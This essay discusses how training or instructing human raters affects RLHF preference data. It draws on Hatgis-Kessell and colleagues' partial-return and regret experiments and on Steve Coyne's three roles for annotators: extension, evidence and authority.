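Small groups are a problem for the other results too. The tests treat every choice as independent evidence, although each person made dozens of them, so a few unusual people could have a large effect. The researchers also removed many participants for failing a comprehension test or preferring an obviously bad outcome. In the first training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. They recruited replacements, but the people who remained may have differed between groups in ways unrelated to the rule they learned.

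In the training experiment, the trained groups and the control group also answered different final questions. The trained groups answered a question that named the measure they had learned, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group said which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the question.

### Changing the model or changing the answers

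The control groups show how much a developer could have gained by switching models without changing how people chose. In the first training experiment, the control group's choices matched partial return 53.7% of the time and regret 68.8%. Switching to the regret model would have improved the match by 15 percentage points without any training, while training people on partial return improved it by 22. In the rewording experiment, switching models would also have improved the match by 15 points, compared with 10 for rewording the question.

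So a better statistical model can achieve much of what training the raters does, at least in this game. Training makes more sense when the better model takes too much computation or when nobody has found one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even if a model perfectly described how people choose, teaching them to choose another way could reveal more about what they value or work with a simpler algorithm.

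When raters compare single chatbot answers, the choice between these two models makes no difference, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows either of them. If the best possible houseplant answer has a value of 1.2, answer A (1.0) has a regret of 0.2 and answer B (0.5) has a regret of 0.7. The difference in regret is 0.5, the same as the difference in value, so both models predict that a rater picks A 62% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of RLHF for language models are of this kind, and expect their approach to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks.

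Suppose that in a longer task, such as a conversation with several turns, a user asks two chatbots what is wrong with a plant. One immediately recommends watering it less, while the other first asks how often the user waters it. After one turn, the first has given more help, but the second may be closer to a correct diagnosis. Raters could reasonably favour either, depending on whether they judge the help given so far or how well the conversation is going.

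### When training improves measurement

Raters can match a model more closely without giving better information. If a developer told raters always to pick the longer answer, a model based on length would predict their choices almost perfectly, but the data would contain no information about what they valued. In the delivery game, researchers could detect this kind of failure because they had set the true rewards, but most judgements about chatbot answers have no such standard to check against.

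Training is more likely to help if the developer tells raters which question to answer but lets them apply their own values. In the conversation example, a developer could ask raters to consider how well each chatbot has prepared for the next turn, but let them decide what makes a conversation go well. If the developer told them that a good chatbot asks questions, the developer would be supplying the value it was supposed to learn from them.

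In the delivery game, people trained on partial return agreed with their rule less than people trained on regret did, giving it an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 compared with 6.3. Someone can correctly report which van has collected more points without thinking that it drove better, so a developer who read that report as an overall preference would be misled. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. In the lottery example, choices based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, and choices based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

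A developer could check whether training raters distorts their choices by training only some of them, fitting a separate system to each group's choices, and asking untrained people which system they prefer. If they prefer the system fitted to the untrained raters' choices, the training would have made the data more consistent but less representative of what people want. This check would work less well for qualities that users cannot easily judge, such as whether medical advice is correct.

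### What raters may be told

Whether a developer should influence raters also depends on the raters' role. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles and how each affects what designers should do with an answer they disagree with. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, designers can overrule them. If raters provide evidence about a fact or a community's beliefs, designers have a reason to reconsider their own view. If raters have authority, designers have a reason to follow the decision because of who made it, even if they think it is wrong.

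The table shows what each role implies for a developer. It divides evidence into two kinds because they call for different raters.

| Role | Suitable raters | Example question | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the designers or with other raters |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement between raters |
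| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither kind of agreement |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither kind of agreement |

Coyne does not discuss training raters to follow a choice model, but his distinctions suggest what a developer could tell people in each role.

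When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can tell them almost anything, including their own answers. The delivery experiments fit this case, because the researchers set the rewards, marked practice answers as right or wrong, and removed people who preferred a van that hit a sheep. A company that wants its chatbot to follow a style guide could train its raters the same way.

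A developer that wants evidence can explain the task, define the answer options and teach raters relevant background facts, but it shouldn't reveal which answer it expects. Showing raters the regret of each option would be circular if calculating that regret requires the values they are supposed to provide. When studying a community's views, the developer can say which community it means, but marking unusual answers as wrong would hide the disagreement it is trying to measure.

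Raters with authority should know that their choices will affect the system, because they are deciding how it should behave. If this knowledge leads them to choose differently, as it did in the ultimatum game, the developer has no reason to correct for it. The developer can also explain how the learner interprets a choice, much as election officials explain how they count votes. But training raters to give approved answers would take the decision away from them.

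Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has this authority just because a company hired them. The raters have to be a random or representative group, and the designers probably have to agree to be bound by the result. Many philosophers would demand more before accepting that a small group can decide for everyone, and Coyne relies on contested arguments for choosing political representatives by lottery.

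A developer can't give raters authority and also require them to extend its own judgement. Asking them both to extend its judgement and to provide evidence of the facts or the community's views usually fails too, because raters can't follow two conflicting standards, unless the designers themselves want to follow those facts or views. Coyne argues that instructions often leave raters unsure which role they have. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean judging them by company policy, by their own judgement or by community standards. Stating the role clearly would be a simple form of training, though Coyne offers no experimental evidence that it would change raters' answers.

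He also warns against telling the public that raters have one role while giving them another. If a company trains raters to apply its own standard and then presents their choices as the public's values, it can appear to share responsibility for decisions it made alone.

Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different qualities, with separate raters and instructions for each. Experts could provide evidence about whether a medication dose is correct, raters following company guidelines could judge the chatbot's tone, and a representative group could have the authority to decide whether the chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Collecting the data separately would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality should count when they conflict. Coyne notes that the same question about roles applies to that decision.
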